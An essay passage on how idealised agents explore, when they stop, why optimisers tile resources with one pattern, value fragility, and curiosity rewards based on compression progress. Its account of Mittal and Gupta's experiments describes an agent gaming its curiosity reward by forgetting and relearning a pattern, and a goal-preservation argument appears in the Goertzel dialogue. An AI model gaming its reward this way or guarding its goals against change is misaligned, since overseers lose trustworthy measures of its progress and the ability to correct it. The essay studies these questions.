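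The cheesecake eater in *If Anyone Builds It* follows the same course, using up one of its billion galaxies on trials. Under Feynman's rule, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent would explore for a billionth of its future if it expected a billion billion meals. That many meals is only a billion per galaxy, and a galaxy could surely supply many more cheesecakes than that, so on those assumptions the eater needs far less than a whole galaxy for trials. If cheesecake quality followed a power law, one galaxy would not be nearly enough.

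Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the worry that such an agent would miss useful inventions. While using up its first galaxy, it could test every technology with the slightest chance of serving its goal.

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky on LessWrong, replied that the boredom essay misdescribed efficient agents. He argued that any efficient search of a mostly unexplored space avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, and that this avoidance is the main outward sign of boredom. In his view, the paperclip maker stops being bored only because it has exhausted its search space, which is a feature of the chosen example. He concluded that boredom is a universal instrumental value.

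Yudkowsky responded to this point in a 2011 interview. He agreed that ideal agents would converge on a solution to the problem of exploration and exploitation, but said that this solution leads to a "boring, worthless, valueless future". Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this. Tyler thought human boredom was largely a means to other ends. People get bored at different rates with different things, and hardly ever with food or sex, so boredom seems to adapt to the task. He also thought that exploring how to expand through a galaxy would inevitably take a very long time, because of the scale of the experiments.

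Tyler is right that an agent without feelings would avoid pointless repetition while it searched, and that some goals would keep it searching for a very long time. But an agent can stop long before it exhausts its search space. In Feynman's restaurant problem, a diner with a million meals to eat settles on a favorite after trying about a thousand dishes, even if the menu is endless. The diner stops because the next dish is unlikely to be enough of an improvement to justify more searching. Tyler is closer to right when quality follows a power law, because the search then takes up a large share of the agent's future, however long that is.

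Human behaviour also partly supports Tyler. Yudkowsky himself wonders whether older people tolerate repetition more easily because they have less time left to use what they discover, as someone following Feynman's rule would. If so, some human boredom works as Tyler says. But not all of it can, because a man with a month to live may still want to eat somewhere other than his favourite restaurant.

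### Agents that consider every possible world

The agents in these puzzles start out knowing a good deal, such as how quality varies or which levers exist. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, starts with much less. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a *prior* (its degree of belief before seeing any evidence), which is usually higher for simpler programs. It then updates these beliefs as evidence arrives and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If unlimited intelligence led to unlimited exploring, we would expect AIXI to do it.

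Hutter conjectured that, in any computable environment, AIXI would in the long run do as well on average as any agent could from the same position. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the agent decides its current way of acting is good enough and that more exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose. AIXI then never learns whether an untried action would have led to something better.

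*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown time, then a reward of 1 every time. The agent believes there is a 1/2 chance that the second button will never give a reward and a 1/4 chance that it does so from the start. Its discount factor is 0.9.

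At the start, the agent should press the second button. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, trying it once and returning to the first button if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. It now thinks there is only a 1 in 103 chance that the button will ever produce a reward. Another try, then or later, is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 for not trying, so the agent goes back to the first button for good. If the second button starts producing rewards at step 200, the agent will get only half the reward it could have had from then on. By the same calculation, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would give up for good after a failure at around step 1,000.

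A bad prior can make matters much worse. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can get stuck on any lever that yields some reward on average, if its prior is dogmatic enough. Suppose an agent starts out strongly believing that any departure from its routine leads to hell, where it never receives reward again. It never departs, so it never sees any evidence against the belief. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such an agent might not explore at all unless its expected reward falls below a set level. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also warns that AIXI's reputation as a theoretical gold standard depends on its prior.

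These results have limits. Leike and Hutter point out that the Bayes-optimal agent (the one that maximises expected reward given its beliefs) comes to act as well as possible if it can always get from any state to any other and looks far enough ahead. The failures arise in worlds with traps, and from beliefs that no sensible designer would choose. Still, the results show that an agent can stop exploring even if it is ideally rational by its own standards and knows in principle about every computable world.

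Researchers can repair AIXI by giving it an extra incentive to explore. An agent called BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq as distracted from maximising reward by its inquisitiveness. Inq eventually acts as well as possible in every computable environment, provided it does not look too far ahead. But under the priors that both agents use, they have only a finite amount to learn, so the chance that they explore falls towards zero.

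The guarantee also puts the agent in danger. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that an agent certain to end up acting optimally in every computable environment must try everything again and again. If it gave up on some course of action after a thousand attempts, it would fail to act optimally in a computable world where attempt 1,001 leads to perfect rewards for ever. So whenever the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, it keeps taking them. If each carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, its chance of surviving a thousand is about one in 23,000.

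The agent can escape this only if the opportunities run out, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They draw a comparison with psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives patients the means to harm themselves. A person whom nothing could harm would be unable to do most things. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields near-perfect rewards forever. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but he disliked knowing that he might be missing something enormous.

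The paper therefore calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. It proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. Mentee asks the mentor less and less often and ends up doing at least as well as the mentor would. But it is not guaranteed to find what the mentor would never try.

For a successor to humanity, the theorem rules out much less than its title suggests. It concerns agents that try every possible action, including jumping off the cliff. A successor could study mathematics or distant stars forever without much danger, and send expendable machines to do many of the risky experiments. It would only have to leave some questions alone, as any agent must to survive.

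### What would keep information valuable

The simplest reason to keep exploring is that the world may change. In the two-button example, the agent takes every failure as a sign that the second button will never work. But suppose the button has one chance in a thousand of starting to work at each step, and then keeps working. After about 95 steps without a try, the chance that it has started working is high enough that pressing it again is better than never pressing it again. So the agent will always go back eventually, until it succeeds. *Restless Bandits and Competition*, an online economics text, draws the same lesson for levers that change over time. A gambler should never entirely give up on a poor lever, because it may have become a good one.

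How much exploring this supports depends on how fast the world changes. In the recipe example, suppose all the qualities change at random every 10,000 meals. The agent tries about 140 recipes after each change, so exploring takes up 1.4 per cent of its meals for as long as it exists. Over a trillion meals it makes 14 billion trials, ten thousand times as many as in an unchanging world. If the qualities changed only once in a million meals, the share would be 0.14 per cent.

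A mature superintelligence may face little change of this kind. The laws of physics appear to stay fixed, and an agent in control of its surroundings could prevent many other changes or keep its factories away from them. If it needed to watch for change, it might read the same instruments at regular intervals, which would be investigation with little novelty. Rivals are harder to control, since an opponent as clever as the agent can keep inventing things the agent has not seen.

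As with the odd patches of ground, an agent can estimate how often inquiries into things nobody has thought to look for will succeed. Suppose each inquiry means giving up one meal, and a successful one would make every later meal 1 per cent better. An agent with no idea how often inquiries succeed might use a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which puts the chance of success after k failures in a row at 1/(k + 2). With a trillion meals ahead of it, the agent would keep going through about ten billion failures, giving up 1 per cent of those meals. If a success improved meals by only a hundredth as much, the agent would stop after a hundredth as many failures.

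That figure is generous because it starts from complete ignorance. A mature superintelligence would have well-tested theories of physics and a long record of what research had produced. If those led it to give a further inquiry no better than one chance in a trillion of success, the inquiry would be worth at most a hundredth of a meal, and the agent would not pursue it. Its estimate might be wrong, and an area it had written off might hold a surprise, but it would have allowed for that when it set the odds at one in a trillion.

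## Why an optimiser may repeat one pattern for ever

An agent that has stopped exploring still has nearly all of its resources left. The cheesecake eater uses them to make one recipe, though it has tasted others that are almost as good. A human with the same resources would surely vary the recipes. Writers on AI call the eater's behaviour *tiling*, which means filling all available resources with copies of one optimal pattern. Whether an agent tiles depends on how its goal adds up the value of many things.

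### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into one copy of pattern A, B or C. To this agent a copy of A is worth 10, a copy of B is worth 9 and a copy of C is worth 8. The patterns could be cheesecakes, paperclips or whole happy lives. If the value of the collection is simply the sum of the values of its parts, then with a copies of A, b of B and c of C it is:

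Total = 10a + 9b + 8c, where a + b + c = 100

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resource, and each unit makes one copy of pattern A, B or C, worth 10, 9 and 8 respectively. Switching a unit from B to A always gains 1, and switching one from C to A always gains 2, however many copies of A there are already, so the agent keeps switching until only A is left. A hundred copies of A are worth 1,000, while an even mix of the three is worth 900. The same reasoning holds for any number of patterns and any budget, so if the objective has no term for variety, the best plan puts everything into the pattern that yields the most per unit of resource.

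Uncertainty about what the patterns are worth does not change this. If the agent thinks A is equally likely to be worth 12 or 7, A's average of 9.5 is still higher than the 9 it would certainly get from another pattern, so it will make only A. It does have a reason to find out A's actual value first.

If each count is replaced by its square root, the total becomes 10√a + 9√b + 8√c. The first copy of A adds 10, the second about 4 and the hundredth only about 0.5. The agent does best when one more copy of any pattern would add the same amount, which happens when 10/√a = 9/√b = 8/√c. The counts are then in the ratio 100 : 81 : 64, or about 41 copies of A, 33 of B and 26 of C. That mixture is worth about 156, against 100 for a hundred copies of A.

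A fixed reward for variety has a much weaker effect. Suppose the agent goes back to adding up every copy, but gets a bonus of 20 for having at least one of each pattern. It makes 98 copies of A, one of B and one of C, for a total of 1,017. With a trillion units it still makes just one B and one C. A larger bonus has the same limitation if it has a ceiling. If variety can never add more than a million in total, and each unit used for something other than A adds at least 1 less than a copy of A would, the agent will use at most a million units for variety, a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources.

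| How the agent values its collection | Best use of 100 units (A, B, C) | Best use of a trillion units |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up every copy | 100, 0, 0 | All A |
| Takes the square root of each count | 41, 33, 26 | 41%, 33%, 26% |
| Adds up every copy, plus 20 for having all three | 98, 1, 1 | All A except one B and one C |
| Takes the square root of the whole sum | 100, 0, 0 | All A |

Diminishing returns prevent tiling only if they apply to each kind of thing separately, though people often assume they are always enough. In the last row they apply only to the total, so the agent still does best by making nothing but A.

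An agent with more than one scarce resource may also use a mixture of patterns. If it is short of both energy and metal, it might use one pattern that saves energy and another that saves metal. But a standard result about additive problems of this sort is that the agent never needs more patterns than it has scarce resources. An agent short of fifty things could do as well as possible with fifty patterns, each repeated for ever.

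Even the square roots do not guarantee variety that a human would recognise, because the result depends on how the agent decides whether two things are of the same kind. Suppose it counts every colour as a new kind, and can make A in a hundred colours, each worth 10. One copy in each colour is worth 1,000, far more than any mixture of A, B and C in a single colour each, so the agent makes only A, in a hundred colours. Yudkowsky raises this problem in *In Praise of Boredom*, the essay that contains his paperclip maker. He imagines aliens who play one level of a video game for ever without getting bored, because the pixels are a slightly different shade each time. He also imagines aliens with a much broader idea of sameness, who might look at one day in the life of one human and take no interest in the rest of us.

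### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky used boredom to make a much larger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. His example goes as follows:

1. Take a mind with almost everything that humans value, and remove only the wish not to do the same thing over and over again.
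2. The mind still has to decide how long to explore, so it searches for the best experience it can produce.
3. Once it stops searching, nothing in its values counts against a repeat.
4. It therefore replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

Yudkowsky thinks a future that repeats one experience for ever would be dull and pointless, even if any human would love to have that experience once. He also thinks nobody would mourn the loss of such a future.

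Yudkowsky adds two more cases. A mind might value the feelings that humans enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made an important discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Or a mind might value everything except subjective experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether the second case is possible. If it is, a successor could investigate the universe for ever and still produce a future that he would call worthless. He claims that more than one single change to human values would be this destructive, but not that every change would be.

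Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligence would not see repetition as a mistake if it lacked boredom, because it would have no standard by which to judge it. He says human values will not "appear from nowhere" to correct it, since valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts to create them.

In terms of the three patterns, Yudkowsky has removed the square roots and kept the numbers. His example also assumes that a repeated experience can satisfy all the remaining human values, including love of discovery. Repetition could not satisfy a mind that wanted its whole civilisation to keep discovering things, because a civilisation can discover each thing only once. But a mind that wanted each person to experience discovery could make a new person every time, and each would work out Pythagoras's theorem for herself, because it would be new to her.

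Human boredom mostly concerns what a person has already done or seen. Someone who is sick of porridge does not mind that millions of strangers are eating it. A successor could therefore inherit boredom exactly as people feel it and still fill the universe with copies of a single life, the best possible one, with as much novelty in it as anyone could want. To avoid this, the successor would have to value differences between lives as well as novelty within them.

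### What a small error costs

Many readers have drawn a broader thesis, known as *value fragility*, from Yudkowsky's essay. It holds that a future optimised for almost-human values could lose nearly everything humans care about. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this thesis. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

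Two sets of values may agree well about the options that people ordinarily face. A superintelligence would search a vastly larger set of options, perhaps every arrangement of matter it could make, and the two sets of values might no longer agree there. If they didn't, the arrangement that scored highest by the wrong values would be no better by the right ones than an arrangement picked at random, which would be worth almost nothing to a human.

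Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. The example of the three patterns shows how much the kind of difference matters. Suppose humans have the square-root values, and an AI has the same values except that it rates A at 11 instead of 10. It makes about 45.5 copies of A, 30.5 of B and 24 of C, which is only 0.1 per cent worse than the best possible result by human standards. An AI that has all three numbers right but lacks the square roots makes a hundred copies of A, and loses 36 per cent of the value by the same standards.

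The second AI does far worse when there are more good patterns it could make. If there were a million equally good patterns, and enough resources to make some of each, tiling with only one would achieve a thousandth of the possible value by human standards. A successor could therefore misjudge how much humans like each thing and do little harm, provided that it shared their preference for having many different things.

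Besides hidden disagreements, value fragility requires an agent that searches widely and gets its way over most of the future. Carlsmith says the commitments behind Yudkowsky's story include the expectation that the future will undergo intense optimisation and the view that sufficiently smart agents will generally seek power. He thinks these commitments are open to question in many ways.

Carlsmith also points out that AIs do not appear in the argument, so it might apply to people too. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on moral systems that agree in everyday life but diverge at the extremes. Utilitarians and religious moralists both think people should give to charity. Alexander suggests that if each took their principles far enough, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious would spend all their time singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious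 stone. Perhaps most people are paperclip makers relative to one another. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips.

The economist Robin Hanson has made the same comparison between AIs and future humans. In 2025, responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, he complained that such arguments prove too much, because they would apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, whether machines or not. We would have to conclude that changed biological descendants would also be joyless and kill anyone weaker than themselves.

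Hanson's complaint is a good one against the claim that any small change in values ruins the future, but it is weaker against the example of boredom. That example is a warning only about descendants who have stopped caring about variety and have the power to fill everything with what they prefer. Descendants could differ from us enormously without being like that. Yudkowsky says in *Value is Fragile* that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible aims and pleasures he could not share, but he expects this only if something like the human wish for such a galaxy is passed on. Whether ordinary human change would pass on that wish is an empirical question that the arithmetic of copies cannot settle.

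### Would a superintelligence keep such a goal?

Some people, including Ben Goertzel, then chairman of the AI company Novamente, find the whole picture absurd because the goal is so silly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) records his exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world different levels of intelligence go with very different probabilities of having particular goals. He had no interest in whether any level of intelligence could *in principle* go with any goal. He thought it really unlikely that a superintelligence would want something as stupid as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice. If somebody built a superintelligence to calculate pi and connected it to the real world, he thought its original goal would very likely be subverted and it would end up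 pursuing something less idiotic.

Muehlhauser replied that he could not see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Bostrom counts keeping one's present goals among the convergent instrumental values, and an agent that stopped wanting to calculate pi would calculate less of it. Muehlhauser also thought the word "intelligence" might be causing confusion, and suggested talking instead about the power to steer the world towards whatever one prefers. Goertzel called this narrow-minded. He said a dog might see a human as an "eating and mating power" and be partly right, but would miss most of what humans do. He suspected that describing a superintelligence in terms of "optimisation" would be similarly incomplete.

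Muehlhauser is right that an agent with a settled goal would have a reason to keep it. But much of Goertzel's doubt is about the period before the goal settles, when engineers are still building or teaching the system and its goals may change in ways nobody intended. Stuart Armstrong's three-step defence of orthogonality in *General Purpose Intelligence*, described earlier, concerns which goals are possible, whereas Goertzel asked which are likely. Goertzel offered no evidence on that either, and admitted that both sides were relying on intuition well beyond what their arguments supported.

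One reader of the dialogue replied that plenty of humans already devote themselves to pi. They look for sequences in it, prove theorems about it, invent faster ways to calculate it and build supercomputers for the job. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks pi is too dull for a clever mind. But the humans who study pi move on from one question about it to the next. An agent that wanted only more digits would have no reason to take up new questions once it had found the best way to calculate them.

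Even if Goertzel were right about silly goals, his argument would not show that the future would be varied, because an agent with a complicated goal can also repeat one pattern. Suppose an agent scores each copy of a pattern on a thousand features, including beauty, wit and kindness, and weighs them in a way that no philosopher could write down. If it adds up the copies' scores, some pattern will have the best score, and the agent will repeat that pattern, however complicated it is.

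Having many separate wants does not by itself produce variety either. The agent with three patterns wants A, B and C, but it makes only A. Variety comes from wants that weaken as the agent satisfies them, so that it turns to something else. Most human wants work this way. A hungry man wants bread more than music, but after dinner he may want music more.

But an agent with many satisfiable wants may also have one that it can never satisfy. Suppose it values outcomes at 1,000√x + y, where x is the number of units of resources it uses for art and y is the number it uses for paperclips. Until x reaches 250,000, another unit adds more value if it goes to art than if it goes to paperclips. An agent with a million units would therefore use a quarter of them for art, while one with a trillion would use 0.000025 per cent. Such an agent could look cultured and many-sided while it had few resources,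 and observers would see little sign of what it would do with vastly more.

An agent whose wants can all be satisfied with modest resources may leave most of the universe alone, and the untouched stars would stay as varied as they are now. If Goertzel is right that superintelligences will not maximise anything, the arithmetic doesn't apply to them. They might or might not repeat themselves, and we would need to know much more about them to say which.

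### One varied galaxy among billions

How bad tiling would be also depends on how value grows with scale. If a successor kept one galaxy full of different lives and tiled all the others, some people would think nearly everything of value had survived, and others that nearly all of it was lost.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many possible futures come close to the best that humanity could achieve. They count a future as half as valuable as the best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction. They call a moral view *fussy* if few futures reach half of the best possible value, and *easygoing* if many do.

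On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to the resources well used, and the independent contributions of large enough regions add up. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that one arrangement must be the most efficient, and that a best possible future recreates it as often as possible. The arrangement might be small, such as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or large, such as a planet that lasts for an epoch. The people on such a planet could lead wonderfully varied lives without knowing that billions of identical planets existed.

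They also think the most efficient arrangement is probably far better than nearly all the others. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If value is distributed like that, a linear view requires very particular tiles. In the earlier example, an even mix was 90 per cent as good as tiling only because the patterns' values, 10, 9 and 8, were close together. If the patterns were worth 1,000, 10 and 1, an even mix would be only about a third as good.

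Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which a hundred billion free and very happy people live in the solar system, in many different cultures, with little suffering. They point out that a linear view would give this up for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. This awkward consequence is one reason to think that value has an upper limit.

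If the total value has an upper limit, repetition can still score higher than variety, but the difference becomes tiny when resources are large. Suppose an agent values copies whose individual values add up to T at T/(T + 100), which can never exceed 1. With 100 units, tiling with A scores 0.909 and the even mix scores 0.900. With a trillion units, the two scores differ by about a trillionth. The agent still tiles, but a very slight preference for variety would be enough to stop it.

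Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most limits would work this way in practice. If the limit is on the value of the whole universe, and the universe is enormous and full of other civilisations, then anything humanity adds is a tiny change, and over a tiny change a curve is almost a straight line. The same effect can turn an agent with a real preference for variety into a tiler. Suppose that a thousand copies of each pattern already exist elsewhere in the universe, and that the agent with the square roots counts those as well. The hundredth new copy of A still adds more than the first new copy of B, so the agent spends its whole budget on A because it believes that the variety already exists elsewhere.

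The remaining option is a limit on the difference that humanity makes, and the result then depends on how good and bad things combine. If the limit applies to the good and the bad separately, one star system's worth of bad things might cancel more than half of the achievable value, even in a civilisation that filled every star it could reach. If it applies to the balance of the two, many futures count as nearly best, and the galaxy of different lives might be enough whatever happened elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this second view hard to believe. It implies that if enormous quantities of good and bad exactly cancelled out, adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

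They also suggest that the value of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one of them greatly reduces the total. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best, as would a world of happy, diverse engineered drones. In their simplest model, with five factors that each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average future has a value of about 0.03. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing a factor to fall below zero would change the results a good deal. It is also not obvious that diversity multiplies the value of everything else, since a clone's happiness may be worth as much to her as anyone else's is to them.

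In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. A future tiled with one pattern might be full of happy lives and very good in absolute terms, yet fall far short of what it could have been.

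### Whether repetition is a loss

Some people would not see a future of endless repetition as falling short. *Hedonists* hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains good experiences and few bad ones. Those who also add up these experiences across lives would think the best future repeats whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of resource. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", meaning matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, at least once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Carlsmith says that various friends of his accept endless repetition of the best experience, though he admits that his social circles are unusual.

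Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves, machines in a state of permanent bliss, without autonomy or growth, would lack almost everything that matters. They add that if only experience matters, a civilisation of artists and scholars would be a tremendous waste of resources that could have gone to the machines.

*Against Against Boredom*, a post on LessWrong, argues that removing people's boredom would serve their feelings but not their well-being, and that we could give them a world full of interesting things instead. A hedonist will not accept the distinction between feelings and well-being. But hedonists also have reason to worry about an agent that fills the world with copies of one pattern, because it will choose the pattern it prefers, which may be something that feels no pleasure, such as paperclips or the digits of pi.

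Hedonists also need to know whether a second copy of an experience adds anything. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two subjectively indistinguishable experiences or just one. He calls these views *Duplication* and *Unification*, and he defends Duplication.

One of his reasons is ethical. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no moral objection to making it. He also considers a universe so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. If Unification were true there, nobody could add or prevent an experience. In 2008 a contributor to a philosophy mailing list, who signed himself Bruno, dismissed this as "wishful thinking". Bruno thought ethics could survive without Duplication, because what matters is how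 common or rare an experience is relative to others. His objection has some force, since an unwelcome moral consequence is weak evidence about how many experiences exist. But someone who is sure that copying the brain would be wrong has to explain why, and Duplication gives an easy explanation.

If Duplication is true, a hedonist who adds up experiences has good reason to fill the available space with copies of one blissful moment, because each copy counts. Under Unification, identical moments count only once, so the same hedonist should produce as many different blissful moments as possible. These moments could differ only slightly. If a slightly bluer sky is enough to make an experience distinct, the hedonist could fill a galaxy with nearly identical experiences.

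Bostrom's conclusion also leaves open how much a second experience is worth. One could agree that there are two experiences and still think, as the agent with the square roots does, that the second adds less than the first. That would be a judgement about value, which facts about brains could not settle. The dispute would not matter to an agent that wanted paperclips, since two identical paperclips are certainly two paperclips.

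## Agents built to want learning

Most of the agents described so far investigate in order to get something else, such as cheesecake or more digits of pi. An engineer can also build an agent whose goal is to learn. Computer scientists have worked on this since 1990 under the name *artificial curiosity*. They usually give a learning agent an *intrinsic reward*, which is a reward for learning or novelty itself, separate from any outside task. An idealised agent that maximises this reward has learning as a final goal by definition, so such a goal is possible. But the designer has to turn "learning" into a number, and the agent does whatever makes that number largest, so formulas that sound alike can produce very different behaviour.

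### Rewards for saved bits

Schmidhuber's theory, which he set out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), treats understanding something as being able to describe it briefly. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write down, and anyone who knows it can record the falls of a thousand apples in far fewer bits than a list of their positions would need. His curious agent works like this:

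1. It stores everything it has ever done and observed.
2. A program called the *compressor* searches this record for regularities and uses them to write the record in fewer bits.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent measures the same record with the old compressor and the new one. The number of bits saved is its reward.
4. A second program, the *controller*, learns to choose actions that lead to more savings.

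An agent's *compression progress* is the number of bits it saves by finding a shorter code for its observations. Suppose the agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and notes each second whether it is on. At first it can't predict the lamp, so it needs one bit per second. Then it notices that the lamp is on only 30 per cent of the time. A code that uses this fact needs about 881 bits, plus 10 to state the percentage. Later the agent notices that the lamp repeats one ten-second pattern, so it needs only 10 bits for the pattern and, say, 20 for the instruction to repeat it.

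| What the agent has noticed | Length of the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 bits | none |
| The lamp is on 30% of the time | 891 bits | 109 |
| The lamp repeats every ten seconds | 30 bits | 861 |
| Nothing further | 30 bits | 0 |

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the description is getting shorter. Once the description can't get any shorter, the data is as beautiful to that observer as it can be, but no longer interesting. A dark room soon becomes boring by this measure because an agent can compress its record of the room almost perfectly, which leaves nothing more to learn. A screen of random dots is also boring, because no compressor can shorten the record. Schmidhuber thinks that people choose music in much the same way, avoiding both the song they have just heard ten times and the one so strange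 that they can't find any pattern in it.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. A compressor that looks only at how often each digit appears needs about 3.3 million bits to store a million digits of pi, but a short program can generate all of them. An agent with that compressor would treat the digits as noise and lose interest in them.

Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would discover for itself whether curiosity was useful, without needing this reward. But he argues that real agents have limited computing power and rarely receive outside rewards, so building curiosity in saves them an enormous amount of time. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

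### What the rewards add up to

The lamp earned the agent 109 and then 861, a total of 970. That is the first length of the record minus the last, 1,000 − 30, and the same is true however many discoveries the agent makes along the way. If L₀ is the length at the start and Lₖ is the length after the k-th improvement, then:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

When the rewards are added up, the intermediate lengths cancel, leaving the first length minus the last. No record can be shorter than zero bits, so the total reward from a fixed record cannot exceed its original length. An agent that loved learning about the lamp and could observe only the lamp would run out of rewards.

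Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, checked this cancellation with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. Their agent earns a reward for getting better at predicting a fixed set of test data that it cannot see or alter. Its total reward then equals its real improvement, and no trick can raise the total forever. If the test data are only a sample, the total can overstate the improvement by at most twice the sampling error, because only the first and last measurements remain after the cancellation. They estimated the size of that error with a standard statistical argument, which they did not check in Lean.

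The same proof covers noise. Suppose an agent believes that a fair coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. A code based on this belief needs about 1.74 bits per toss on average. Once the agent learns that the coin is fair, it needs 1 bit per toss and can never do better. Over a fixed record of 1,000 tosses, it can therefore earn at most about 737 bits, for correcting its own mistake.

Mittal and Gupta also showed how easily the guarantee fails. If the designer ignores negative rewards, the agent isn't penalized for getting worse. It can forget the lamp's pattern, relearn it and collect another 970 bits, as often as it likes. In their experiment, a model that did this collected 1.417 units of reward while its real performance fell slightly. In another experiment, they scored progress on data that the learner had selected, and the score overstated progress on the fixed test about fortyfold.

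Schmidhuber's agent measures progress on its own growing record, so its total reward has no fixed ceiling. New observations make the record longer, but the agent pays no penalty for this, because it tests the old and new compressors on the record as it now stands. Its total reward is therefore:

first length − last length + the bits that each new observation needed on arrival

Suppose the agent finds a second lamp, which repeats a different ten-second pattern. If the agent's compressor doesn't yet expect lamps to repeat, 1,000 seconds of watching add 1,000 bits to the record. When the agent spots the pattern, it saves 990 of those bits, since it already has the instruction for repeating. Its total savings rise to 1,960 bits.

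After several lamps, the compressor will predict that every lamp repeats every ten seconds. A new lamp then adds only the 10 bits of its own pattern, which can't be compressed if the patterns are random. The agent gets no reward for learning that pattern, even though it has never seen it before. It would therefore stop collecting lamps much sooner than an agent that loved novelty. To keep getting reward, it needs to find new kinds of regularity, which the universe may or may not keep supplying.

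Boredom in this theory is only the absence of reward. When nothing is left to compress, every action earns zero reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Designers usually add the intrinsic reward to an external one, so the external goal takes over at that point. An agent rewarded both for compression progress and for making as much cheesecake as possible would do science and then, if the discoveries ran out, make cheesecake for the rest of time.

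### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, used a simpler formula. A neural network predicted what the agent would sense next, and the agent's reward was the size of the error. The idea was that an agent learns most where its predictions are worst. In 1991 he pointed out that some errors never shrink, so an agent rewarded for errors will seek out whatever is random or too hard for its network and stay there. He therefore switched to rewarding improvement in the predictions.

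A curious agent in front of a television showing static cannot predict the next frame, so it gets a reward for each one. The static is a more reliable source of reward than anything else in the building. Researchers now call this the *noisy-television problem*.

Despite this flaw, prediction error came back into use, largely because measuring it takes little computing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that measuring how much a model improves with each new piece of data takes a lot of computing and is hard to do on a large scale.

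Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to keep prediction error as an easily computed reward while removing the noise. They trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken from the situations before and after it. To do this, the network has to encode things that the agent's actions change, and its training doesn't push it to encode anything else. A second network predicts only these encoded features of the next situation, and its error is the reward. Leaves blowing in the background should earn the agent nothing, because they don't help the first network infer the action.

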